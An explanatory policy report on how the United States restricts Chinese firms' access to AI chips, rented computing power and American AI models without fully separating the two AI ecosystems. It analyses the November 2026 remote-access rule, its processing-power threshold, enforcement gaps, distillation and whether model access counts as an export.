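# Limiting Chinese firms' access to US AI models without fully separating the two countries' AI ecosystems

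## What does it mean to limit access without separating the two ecosystems?

The United States has restricted what Chinese companies can get from its artificial intelligence (AI) industry since October 2022, when it placed the most powerful AI chips under export controls. Later rules restricted American investment in Chinese AI and, in November 2026, the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. Beijing has also imposed limits while it tries to replace American technology with domestic products. The two countries' AI ecosystems still have many connections, and Americans disagree over whether Washington can cut some of them and keep the rest.

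By early December 2026, Nvidia, the leading US designer of AI chips, had stopped shipping even the chips Washington had licensed for China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The rule on rented computing power was about two weeks old, and senators had drafted tougher bills. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping were maintaining what ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) called a "fragile truce on trade". Yet in June, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, had been on track to spend more than $1 billion a year with Microsoft, mostly on models from the US developer OpenAI, according to Constantin's *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (2026).

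### The AI stack and what still crosses it

An AI product depends on several layers of technology, which engineers call the stack. The bottom layer consists of chips that perform huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Data centres house thousands of these chips, and software such as Nvidia's CUDA lets programmers use them. Developers use this processing power, or compute, to train and run models. Other firms build applications on the models, such as chatbots or translation features in shopping apps. Every layer also depends on people and money, which move between the two countries too.

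US law bans the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia's H200, from its older Hopper generation, is one step down. In January 2026 Washington began to consider H200 export applications case by case, and it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, subject to a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the United States. Beijing then imposed its own limits. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, found that each company had to keep most of its US allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, AsiaOne reported, but around 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because they lacked Chinese approval. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced a halt without giving a reason.

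A firm that cannot import a chip can pay to use one abroad. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities are investigating over suspected chip diversion, provides compute to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, US rules did not count such a service as an export for nearly twenty years. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close what many see as a gap in the government's powers, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The bill still needs Senate approval. The November rule targets the same trade by controlling the chips that go into the data centres.

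Most restrictions on closed models, which developers keep on their own or a partner's servers, come from company policies, and these differ. OpenAI and Anthropic decline to sell directly in China. Microsoft sets its own China policy and sells OpenAI's models there through its Azure cloud to buyers including Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent. OpenAI and Google also confirmed that they supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*. Anthropic bars Chinese companies and their foreign offices. It was tightening that ban in July after reports that Ant and ByteDance had reached its Claude models through overseas entities and cloud services, according to Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*. The US government has also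 restricted access to closed models, with a June 2026 order that cut off non-Americans from Anthropic's latest models. Lo (2026) criticised the order in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*.

Full separation could also deprive the United States of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone may download. Most Chinese developers release their models this way, and Microsoft offers customers R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as Tao (2026) noted in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. In October the Department of Homeland Security published an order requiring federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and third-party products developed using them. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) adds that agencies can request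 exceptions. The order does not affect private and personal use, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Beijing may pose a larger threat to US access to Chinese models. In July China's commerce ministry was discussing limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, according to The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* (2026).

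AI researchers move mostly from China to the United States. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had made the opposite journey, although the Trump administration has made foreign hiring harder. That ratio can mislead, because more Chinese researchers now stay at home. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* cites a study by the think tank Carnegie China that put the share of top AI researchers working in China at 40.6 per cent in 2025, up from 27.1 per cent in 2022, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 per cent. Visa limits and security reviews most affect students and mid-career engineers. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," a Singapore-based analyst named Li said in *The new frontier in the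 US-China AI race* (2026), meaning the know-how that people seldom write down.

US investors have been subject to a screening programme since January 2025. It bans investment in Chinese developers of AI systems that meet certain tests based on use or training compute, and requires notice of some other deals, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop those tests and ban investment in Chinese developers of any AI system. A final rule is due by 13 March 2027, and Beijing is also building up its own outbound restrictions, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) reported that the proposal would still exempt stock purchases and deals of $50,000 or less.

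| Link | What still passes | Main direction | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licensed H200s until autumn 2026; no further shipments planned | US to China | US export licences; Chinese import approval |
| Rented compute | Use of US-designed chips in third countries | US technology to Chinese customers | US law, above a set amount, since November 2026 |
| Closed models | Access through Microsoft and through foreign subsidiaries | US to China | Mostly company policy; a US order on Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 |
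| Open-weight models | Downloads, and hosting by cloud companies | Both | US law for federal civilian agencies; Chinese limits under discussion in July 2026 |
| Research and staff | Researchers, students, shared events | Mostly China to US | Visa rules, security reviews and export controls |
| Investment | Stock purchases and deals outside the banned categories | US to China | US law, with a wider ban proposed; Chinese outbound rules |

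### How export controls work

An export control requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology can go to certain places, users or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues and enforces the controls that matter most for AI. A licence requirement is not always a ban, because BIS can either refuse nearly everyone or weigh each application, as it has for the H200 since January. Its rules also apply after the first sale, so a distributor in one foreign country may need American permission to send a chip to another.

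BIS can require a licence for particular products. In October 2022 it added advanced chips, and computers that contain them, to its list of controlled goods, according to Converge Digest's *Summary of new US multilateral controls*. It can also require a licence for particular destinations. The November 2026 rule does this for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, though buyers with a US parent can qualify for an exclusion. To control particular users, BIS names them on the Entity List, which contains foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. A single update under President Biden added 140 of them, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. BIS can also control particular uses, so the same chip may need a licence for one purpose but not for another.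 The 2022 rule covered items meant for Chinese supercomputers, and the 2026 rule covers chips for data centres that supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

The effect of a limit depends on which firms count as Chinese. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the 2026 rule classifies customers by their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese when it rents compute, but legally it did not when it bought access to an American model in July. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) attributed the legality of those sales to controls that target particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not a restricted location. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms with alleged military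 ties, but being listed does not by itself prohibit anyone from selling it a model.

### Access, weights and distillation

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, and the developer has no practical way to take the copy back. A customer with only model access sends questions through an app or a programming interface and gets answers, while the developer keeps the weights, can monitor the traffic and can close the account.

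Export law was designed for items that are transferred, so it covers model weights more easily than access to models. BIS introduced a control on certain advanced weights in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the weights category, Morrison Foerster notes. American companies still have strong commercial reasons to guard the weights of their closed models.

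Distillation blurs the line between using a model and having its weights. It means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer collects the stronger model's answers to a large set of questions and trains its own model to produce similar ones, without needing the stronger model's weights. A company that has bought only access can thus gain some of the stronger model's ability, which is why American developers worry about who their customers are as well as where their weights are kept. In June 2026 OpenAI disconnected users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distillation and informed the US government, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times investigation. Google's terms also forbid distillation, but enforcement depends on noticing it among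 ordinary traffic.

### Which Chinese firms?

Chinese firms have very different uses for American AI. Developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai train their own models, so they need compute and could benefit from distillation. Cloud companies buy chips in bulk and rent them out, so a sale to one of them may serve hundreds of other customers. Ordinary businesses, such as retailers and banks, want models to answer customers or write code and don't plan to build rival models. Any of these firms can have subsidiaries abroad, which may serve foreign customers or may just obtain access for the parent.

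The largest companies are hard to classify because they belong in several groups at once. Alibaba develops models, runs a cloud, sells goods online and has a Singapore arm. A rule that lets "ordinary businesses" buy access would have to specify whether Alibaba's shopping division qualifies. Even then, a seller can rarely tell which division will use the model's answers, and limits that depend on the customer work only as well as the seller knows that customer.

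### When does a limit count as partial?

Full separation would end trade, shared use and cooperation between the two countries at every layer of the AI stack. Chinese firms could not legally buy or rent American AI chips or use American models. Neither country could use the other's open-weight models, and joint research, cross-border hiring and investment would stop. Graduated restrictions vary with the product, amount, customer or use, and leave the rest of the exchange open.

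The debate in Washington has three positions. Advocates of full separation argue that any American chip, model or dollar that reaches Chinese AI strengthens a rival. Supporters of graduated restrictions want to sell widely but withhold what is dangerous. BIS (2026) similarly pairs "global adoption of American technology" with protection for sensitive technologies. Supporters of continued sales argue that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country", as Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang put it (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

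To tell a partial limit from a step in full separation, one has to look both inside the layer it touches and outside it. Inside, some Chinese customers must still be able to buy something useful. For closed models that means, at the least, that ordinary Chinese businesses can use some American models, even if developers cannot. For compute it means that Chinese firms can rent a worthwhile amount without a licence, or can realistically get one. Outside that layer, these links have to survive the limit:

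- legal trade in at least some AI chips;
- use of each other's open-weight models by private companies and individuals;
- joint research, and the freedom of researchers to take jobs across the border;
- some lawful investment.

A total ban on Chinese use of American closed models would fail the first half of this test because it goes further than a graduated restriction. It could pass the second half because it would completely cut off only one layer, which is well short of full separation.

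The links between the two ecosystems must also be used in practice. The US policy on Nvidia's H200 was a good example of graduated restriction on paper, since it allowed sales of a second-tier chip to named customers with a licence for each sale. But Beijing held back the imports and Nvidia stopped the shipments, so by late November the trade had stopped even though US policy still allowed it. The American regulations alone were therefore not enough to tell whether that link was open.

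## How does the United States limit the computing power Chinese firms can rent?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent chips overseas, for example in Malaysia, that US export controls stopped it from buying. Even Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, could rent overseas data centres with legitimate access to controlled chips, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. On 19 November, BIS closed part of this gap with a rule that requires a licence when the rented computing power exceeds a threshold.

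### Why renting did not count as exporting

The gap dates back to an October 2008 letter asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether export rules covered cloud computing, in which customers run programs on a provider's machines. BIS (2009) answered that they did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality either. However, an American who knew that the service would directly help certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work still needed a licence.

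The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to software. A foreign user who runs a program on a US server without downloading it "sends its data to the cloud for processing" and gets the results back, so no software leaves the country. Foreign government agencies could therefore use some encryption programs on American servers without the licence they might have needed to download them.

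Latham & Watkins stress that BIS wrote these opinions for specific facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing. They mattered little while cloud services were mostly storage and office software, but became more important in October 2022, when the United States began to control exports of AI chips. A rented chip can do the same computations as an owned one, so a Chinese firm with a fast connection and a willing cloud provider could get much of the computing power that the new controls withheld. Renting does leave the customer more exposed, since the provider can see its bills and traffic and can cut off its service.

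### Two attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal mainly required companies to collect and report information, and renting to a Chinese customer would have stayed legal. It covered only American providers and their resellers, so a Singapore company renting out its own Nvidia chips would have had nothing to report. Commerce did not finish the rule before President Biden left office. In January 2025 Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI-training part, but the customer checks rested on a different order, which he had signed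 in 2021.

A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would take a more direct route by letting BIS require licences for remote access. The bill defines this as a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under US export jurisdiction. The Commerce Secretary would first have to find that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed an early version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The current version came out of committee 51 to 0 and passed the House 369 to 22 in January 2026. Its Senate sponsors also come from both parties, and their text mentions training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or repressive surveillance.

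The bill has not advanced, despite that much support. The tracker wtfvote.us' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists the Senate version's last action as its referral to the Banking Committee on 17 December 2025, the day senators introduced it. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will expire and its sponsors will have to start again. Even if it became law, BIS would still have to decide which items, users and uses need a licence, because the bill grants a power without specifying how to use it.

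### How the November 2026 rule works

The new rule controls the movement of chips, based on who will use their computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds § 744.24 to the export regulations. This section requires a licence to export an advanced AI chip, send it from one foreign country to another, or transfer it within a foreign country, if the party doing so has "knowledge" that the chip will go into a data centre supplying a significant volume of computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule does not settle whether renting out a chip is itself an export, as the bill was meant to do.

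Suppose a server maker wants to sell 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips to a Malaysian data centre, which plans to rent half of them to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing AI developer. The B200 is a covered item. Export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American content, but this control has no such exemption, Morrison Foerster notes, so it applies even if the servers are made in Taiwan.

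The rule also depends on what the seller knows. In export law, knowledge includes not only certainty but also "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. A seller who has seen the Malaysian company's customer list cannot claim ignorance, and the rule requires "robust due diligence", including checks on direct and indirect ownership. Those checks would show that the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in Beijing. The customer's Singapore address does not exempt it, because the rule applies according to where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule also covers parents in Macau and in Country Group D:5, the US regulatory category for countries under US arms embargoes. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 of these countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. China here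 includes Hong Kong.

The last test is volume. The rule's limit is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the 1,000 that the Beijing developer wants total about 36 million, three times the limit, and the deal needs a licence.

BIS will review applications case by case and can approve the deal, refuse it or attach conditions. The rules for physical sales are stricter. Under the chip rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) revised in January, an application to sell a B200 to a buyer in China still faces a presumption of denial. Yet a Chinese company can rent a few hundred B200s abroad without applying for a licence, and can apply to rent more. A partial limit needs this sort of difference between renting and buying. How much the difference matters in practice depends on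 how many licences BIS grants, and by early December the rule was too new to tell.

A data centre cannot avoid the licence requirement by waiting until the chips are installed, because export law treats a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. If the Malaysian company first rented its chips to a Japanese bank and later switched them to the Beijing developer, it would need a licence for the switch, even if it had no part in the original export.

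Operators also have to count linked sites together, because the threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", meaning sites networked so that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one whole. The rule is less clear about whether to count customers together. Its summary refers to supplying "companies", while its background section refers to "an entity". The limit could therefore apply to each Chinese customer separately or to all of them combined, in which case ten tenants would share one allowance. A cautious operator will assume that the limit covers all Chinese customers combined.

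The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which product or video to show next, because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption lets companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose businesses depend on recommendations, rent large numbers of chips for that purpose. But the same chips can train a language model. According to the 2008 letter to BIS, a cloud provider cannot see the program its customer runs. If that is still true of some providers, they will have trouble showing that a cluster is used only for recommendations.

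Services that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions". The same rule also requires a licence for chip exports to five countries and repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, but these changes affect renting less directly.

### What can a firm do with 12 million TPP?

Shortly before the Commerce Department released its remote access rule, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described it as preventing Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely. The final rule still allows them quite a lot of remote access to these chips.

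TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so its TPP is the same. This is consistent with the January rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security named the H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000.

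Dividing 12 million by these figures gives 757 H100s or 333 B200s. Adding one more of either chip would put the data centre over the threshold. The two clusters have almost the same peak power, so the H100 cluster can represent both.

The full training of DeepSeek's V3, the model that preceded R1, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, according to DeepSeek's technical report. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips but the same speed for this kind of arithmetic. With 757 of these chips, the training would take about 3,680 hours, or five months. A company with 10,000 of them could in principle do it in 12 days.

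The same cluster could not practically train larger models. Meta reported using 30.84 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024. The cluster would need more than four and a half years to do that. But much smaller training jobs also matter. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, with further training that took about 147,000 H800-hours, according to its paper in *Nature*. The cluster could do that training in about eight days.

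| Job | Published chip-hours | Time on 757 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1, starting from V3 | 147,000 | 8 days |
| Full training of DeepSeek's V3 | 2.788 million | 5 months |
| Training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 4.7 years |

These times hold only if the cluster runs without interruption and as efficiently as the original. They also leave out the failed experiments that precede a successful run, which DeepSeek excluded from its V3 figure. A laboratory with only this cluster would therefore need longer than five months to develop V3 from scratch. V3 dates from December 2024, so a company that reproduced it today would be far behind. Training a model from scratch to match the leading models of 2026 is not realistic on a cluster this size.

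But few firms need to train a model from scratch. They can download an open-weight model and use their chip-hours to improve it, and the R1 figure suggests that a few hundred chips can achieve a lot. They can also run models for customers. DeepSeek disclosed in early 2025 that it served V3 and R1 on an average of about 1,800 H800s, which produced 168 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in a day. At that rate, the threshold cluster could produce about 70 billion a day. BIS says it wants to keep Chinese firms from the computing power needed for "training or running" advanced models, but a threshold of 12 million TPP restricts large training runs much more than everyday use.

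The threshold also measures computing speed, not total computation, so a firm can run its 757 chips for a week or for five years without crossing it. Because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power, firms will be able to train better models below the threshold each year unless BIS lowers it.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Renting computing power is harder to detect than smuggling chips, because nobody has to move heavy servers past customs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warned, about licensed H200s inside China, that shell entities can hide who benefits and that officials would find it very hard to verify how buyers use the chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia are easier to inspect, but customers there can hide at least as easily. A Chinese developer can ask a friendly company in Singapore to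 sign the contract, and that company can rent from a reseller who rents from the data centre. The rule forbids this, since it covers "direct or indirect" access, but the data centre's operator still has to find out who the real customer is.

A start-up can also lawfully avoid the ultimate-parent test by moving its headquarters, as the AI company Manus did when it left China for Singapore in 2025. If the move is genuine and the firm has no Chinese parent company at any level, it no longer counts as Chinese under § 744.24, regardless of who founded it or where its engineers grew up. Such moves bring talent and investment out of China, so a policy that aims for less than full separation should probably tolerate them, even though some would call them evasion.

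A developer could also split the work across sites. Renting 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would provide 7,000 in total, with no operator over the limit. For ten separate experiments, or for serving customers in ten cities, this works almost as well as one large cluster. A single big training run is harder to split, because the chips have to exchange results constantly and connections between distant sites are slow. Researchers are making this easier. In 2024 the American company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents, though that model was far smaller than V3. A customer who joined ten sites for one run would arguably have linked them "through digital links", as Morrison Foerster describes the rule, but the operators might not know.

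Washington claims authority over advanced chips made anywhere with American technology, which includes practically everything from Nvidia and its US rival AMD. Its power over data center operators is narrower. BIS can refuse future chips to an operator that ignores the rule and can put it on the Entity List. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and other penalties. An operator that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips therefore has a strong reason to comply. An operator that already has enough chips and does no business with Americans has much less to fear, and one that uses Huawei processors instead doesn't need Nvidia's supply.

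There may also be a gap inside the United States. The rule applies to data centres "wherever located", but its licence requirement covers only exports, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. An American cloud company that buys a chip and uses it in Virginia does none of these, so renting that chip to a Chinese customer abroad appears to fall outside the licence requirement, as it did under the 2009 opinion. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over that rental too. The gap is strange in a rule meant to protect American computing power, but it is perhaps less dangerous than it looks, because American providers are easier to watch and may refuse such customers anyway.

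These difficulties combine in the case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and writes that some of the chips may have ended up in China. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) likewise reports that officials suspect Megaspeed, but not that it has been found guilty. Nvidia said in 2025 that its own inquiry had given it no reason to believe anyone had diverted its products.

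The case involves two separate activities. Sending the chips to China without a licence was already illegal before November 2026. Renting them to Chinese customers from Malaysia or Indonesia was generally legal, but now needs a licence above the threshold. A company of that size would exceed the threshold, because 333 B200s at an assumed $40,000 each would cost about $13 million, roughly a thousandth of the reported deals. The rule should therefore make it easier to act against a large regional provider whose customers are known to be Chinese. It does much less about the suspected shipments to China, because Section 744.24 covers who uses a data centre's computing power and contains no method for checking that the chips are still in the building. Investigators would still have to find any chips already in China.

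The rule has the best chance of stopping large-scale renting. A customer who needs 5,000 chips in one place for months spends tens of millions of dollars, and few operators could honestly claim not to know who was paying. Smaller and scattered use will be much harder to find, and much of it is legal.

### Does the rule cover questions to a hosted model?

Many Chinese companies never rent chips and pay only for answers from a model that someone else runs. It is unclear whether a customer like ByteDance, which has a billion-dollar Microsoft bill, receives "computing power".

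In its 2014 opinion, BIS considered almost exactly the situation of somebody who queries a hosted model, using software on another company's server without downloading any of it. The opinion covers only whether software has been exported, while the new licence applies to the chips. BIS could therefore leave the opinion fully in force and still require the data centre to have a licence. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the new rule does not, on its face, "entirely upend" the agency's earlier position but materially narrows it.

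The rule could be read as covering a data centre devoted to answering one Chinese customer's questions. The phrase "direct or indirect access", the words "to or for" a company, and the stated concern with running models as well as training them all support that reading. But BIS describes the rule's purpose mainly as stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models, and this customer cannot load its own model, start a training run or otherwise choose what the chips compute. A renter of chips can do all of these things, which suggests that BIS had renters in mind.

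The uncertainty matters for ByteDance but hardly for an ordinary business, since a retailer's translation queries, for example, will not keep hundreds of top chips busy all year. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour assumed in DeepSeek's V3 report, 757 H100s cost about $13 million a year. If only a tenth of a $1 billion bill paid for computing at that rate, it would cover 5,700 H100s running continuously for a year. If a cloud company balances this work between several sites, those sites could count as linked. The chips' location also matters, because the licence requirement may not cover chips that never left the United States.

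So the rule practically settles the question for small customers but leaves it unclear for the largest ones. BIS could resolve it in one sentence, for example by saying that a customer who only receives a model's outputs does not receive computing power. This would fit a policy of graduated restrictions but would not address distillation.

### Legal and industry objections

The most basic objection is that BIS may lack the authority to impose this control. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors the Senate bill, argued that under existing law the agency "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model remotely on American chips. If he was right, BIS may have needed the bill to pass before it could issue its rule. BIS calls the control "a logical extension of existing controls", since companies with Chinese parents already needed a licence to obtain such chips in any country.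 The design of § 744.24 supports this reply for new shipments, because BIS clearly may attach conditions to an export. The reply is weaker for chips that have been running in Malaysia for two years, because the rule requires a licence within 90 days even if the chips stay where they are and the same operator keeps serving the same Chinese customer.

Morrison Foerster also considers some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators had relied on the 2009 opinion for almost eighteen years, and they would have a strong grievance if BIS now treated their old contracts as violations. A court might never hear it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 shields most BIS decisions from the ordinary kind of lawsuit against federal agencies. The Act also let BIS put the rule into force without consulting the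 public first. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, four weeks before existing services need their licences, so many operators will have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

BIS stated in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. This does not make the rule invalid, but BIS staff will have to interpret wording they did not write, including unclear terms such as "an entity" and "companies".

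In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) treated a data-centre owner's ability to get competitive chips into a foreign site as critical. Now the owner must also know who will use the chips, who owns those users, and whether a takeover might change a customer's parent company. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) had predicted that the bill would probably lead to customer verification and records of individual transactions, and the rule imposes much of that burden without the bill. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is expensive because cloud companies share work between sites to keep their chips in use.

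BIS can reasonably answer that the threshold spares small customers and that the recommender exemption protects a large and harmless business. But the rule also creates work when customers are below the limit, because an operator has to check their ownership and add up their use to find that out. Some operators will find it simpler to turn away anyone with a Chinese connection, even customers who would stay within the 757 H100s the rule allows.

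The Institute for Security and Technology sees a broader shift in export controls, from blocking particular shipments to managing the use of computing power for as long as it lasts. It expects real trade-offs with commercial competitiveness. A Malaysian operator that loses its Chinese customers may buy fewer Nvidia chips, and Chinese cloud companies would readily serve those customers instead. Supporters of the rule reply that controls on chip sales mean little without it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argued for the bill by saying that American chips outside China were fuelling the Communist Party's AI ambitions. Both sides have a point, and the threshold has to balance their concerns. If BIS set it at a tenth of its present level, the rule would cut off much of the fine-tuning and everyday use that ordinary businesses need. If BIS set it ten times higher, a Chinese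 developer could train a V3 abroad in about two weeks.

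## Can the US government restrict who uses an American AI model?

The November rule controls chips, but BIS has no equivalent rule for Chinese companies that query a model on an American developer's servers. The US government has used export controls against that kind of access only once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department lifted the order 18 days later without settling whether export law had allowed it.

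### Is access to a model an export?

US export regulations cover commodities, software and technology. A company exports when it sends any of these out of the United States, or when it releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Lawyers call the second case a "deemed export" because the law treats it as an export to that person's home country.

If an engineer in Hangzhou asks Claude to find an error in some code, the engineer receives text but not the model's weights or the software that runs them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government could try to control: the weights, the answers, and access to the running model.

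The weights are clearly technology, but a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers, who may work with the weights directly, rather than the engineer in Hangzhou.

Some of an AI model's answers could count as exports. Export regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, so working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but translations of a Chinese retailer's product descriptions would not.

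Access as a whole is the hardest to fit into the law. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The government could reply that distillation turns access into a slow release of the model. But the regulations already cover a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer executes, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Distillation arguably releases less, since it copies some of a model's abilities but not its weights.

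BIS's past opinions also favour the developers. Besides the cloud computing opinions of 2009 and 2014, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites one from 2011, and all three were still on the agency's website in June. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that they apply only if the foreign user receives no code, licence key or controlled technology. A model's answer would fail that test if it contained controlled technology, but an ordinary answer would not.

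The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that its members also thought BIS lacked power over remote use, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove a doubt. Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, whom the Cato Institute quotes, see a deeper problem in that the rules were designed for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". A model generates new text for every user, and its developer may not know who the user is.

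Sanctions law covers services more easily. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. However, the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

### Classification 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has written only one standing control for AI models, and it avoided this problem by covering only their weights. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the control in January 2025 as classification 4E091. According to JD Supra, it required a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if training the model took at least 10²⁶ operations. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1 405B, a little over a third of the threshold, and that model would have been exempt anyway because its weights were open.

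BIS also tried to stop foreign companies from getting round the control. It extended its authority to some weights produced abroad with American technology. According to Faegre Drinker, it also warned US cloud companies to look out for cases in which a foreign company's American subsidiary rents computing power, trains a model above the threshold and sends the weights to the parent's home country. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, whether the warning applied depended on where the customer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. BIS used the same test for rented chips in November 2026.

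None of this would have stopped ByteDance from paying for a model's answers, since 4E091 did not cover access. BIS also never enforced 4E091. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the wider rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce any of it. Commerce did not repeal the rule, however, and a year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which advises Congress, decided partly against the department. According to Pillsbury, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule under the law that lets Congress review regulations. The 4E091 classification stayed in the federal code until BIS removed it on 19 November 2026.

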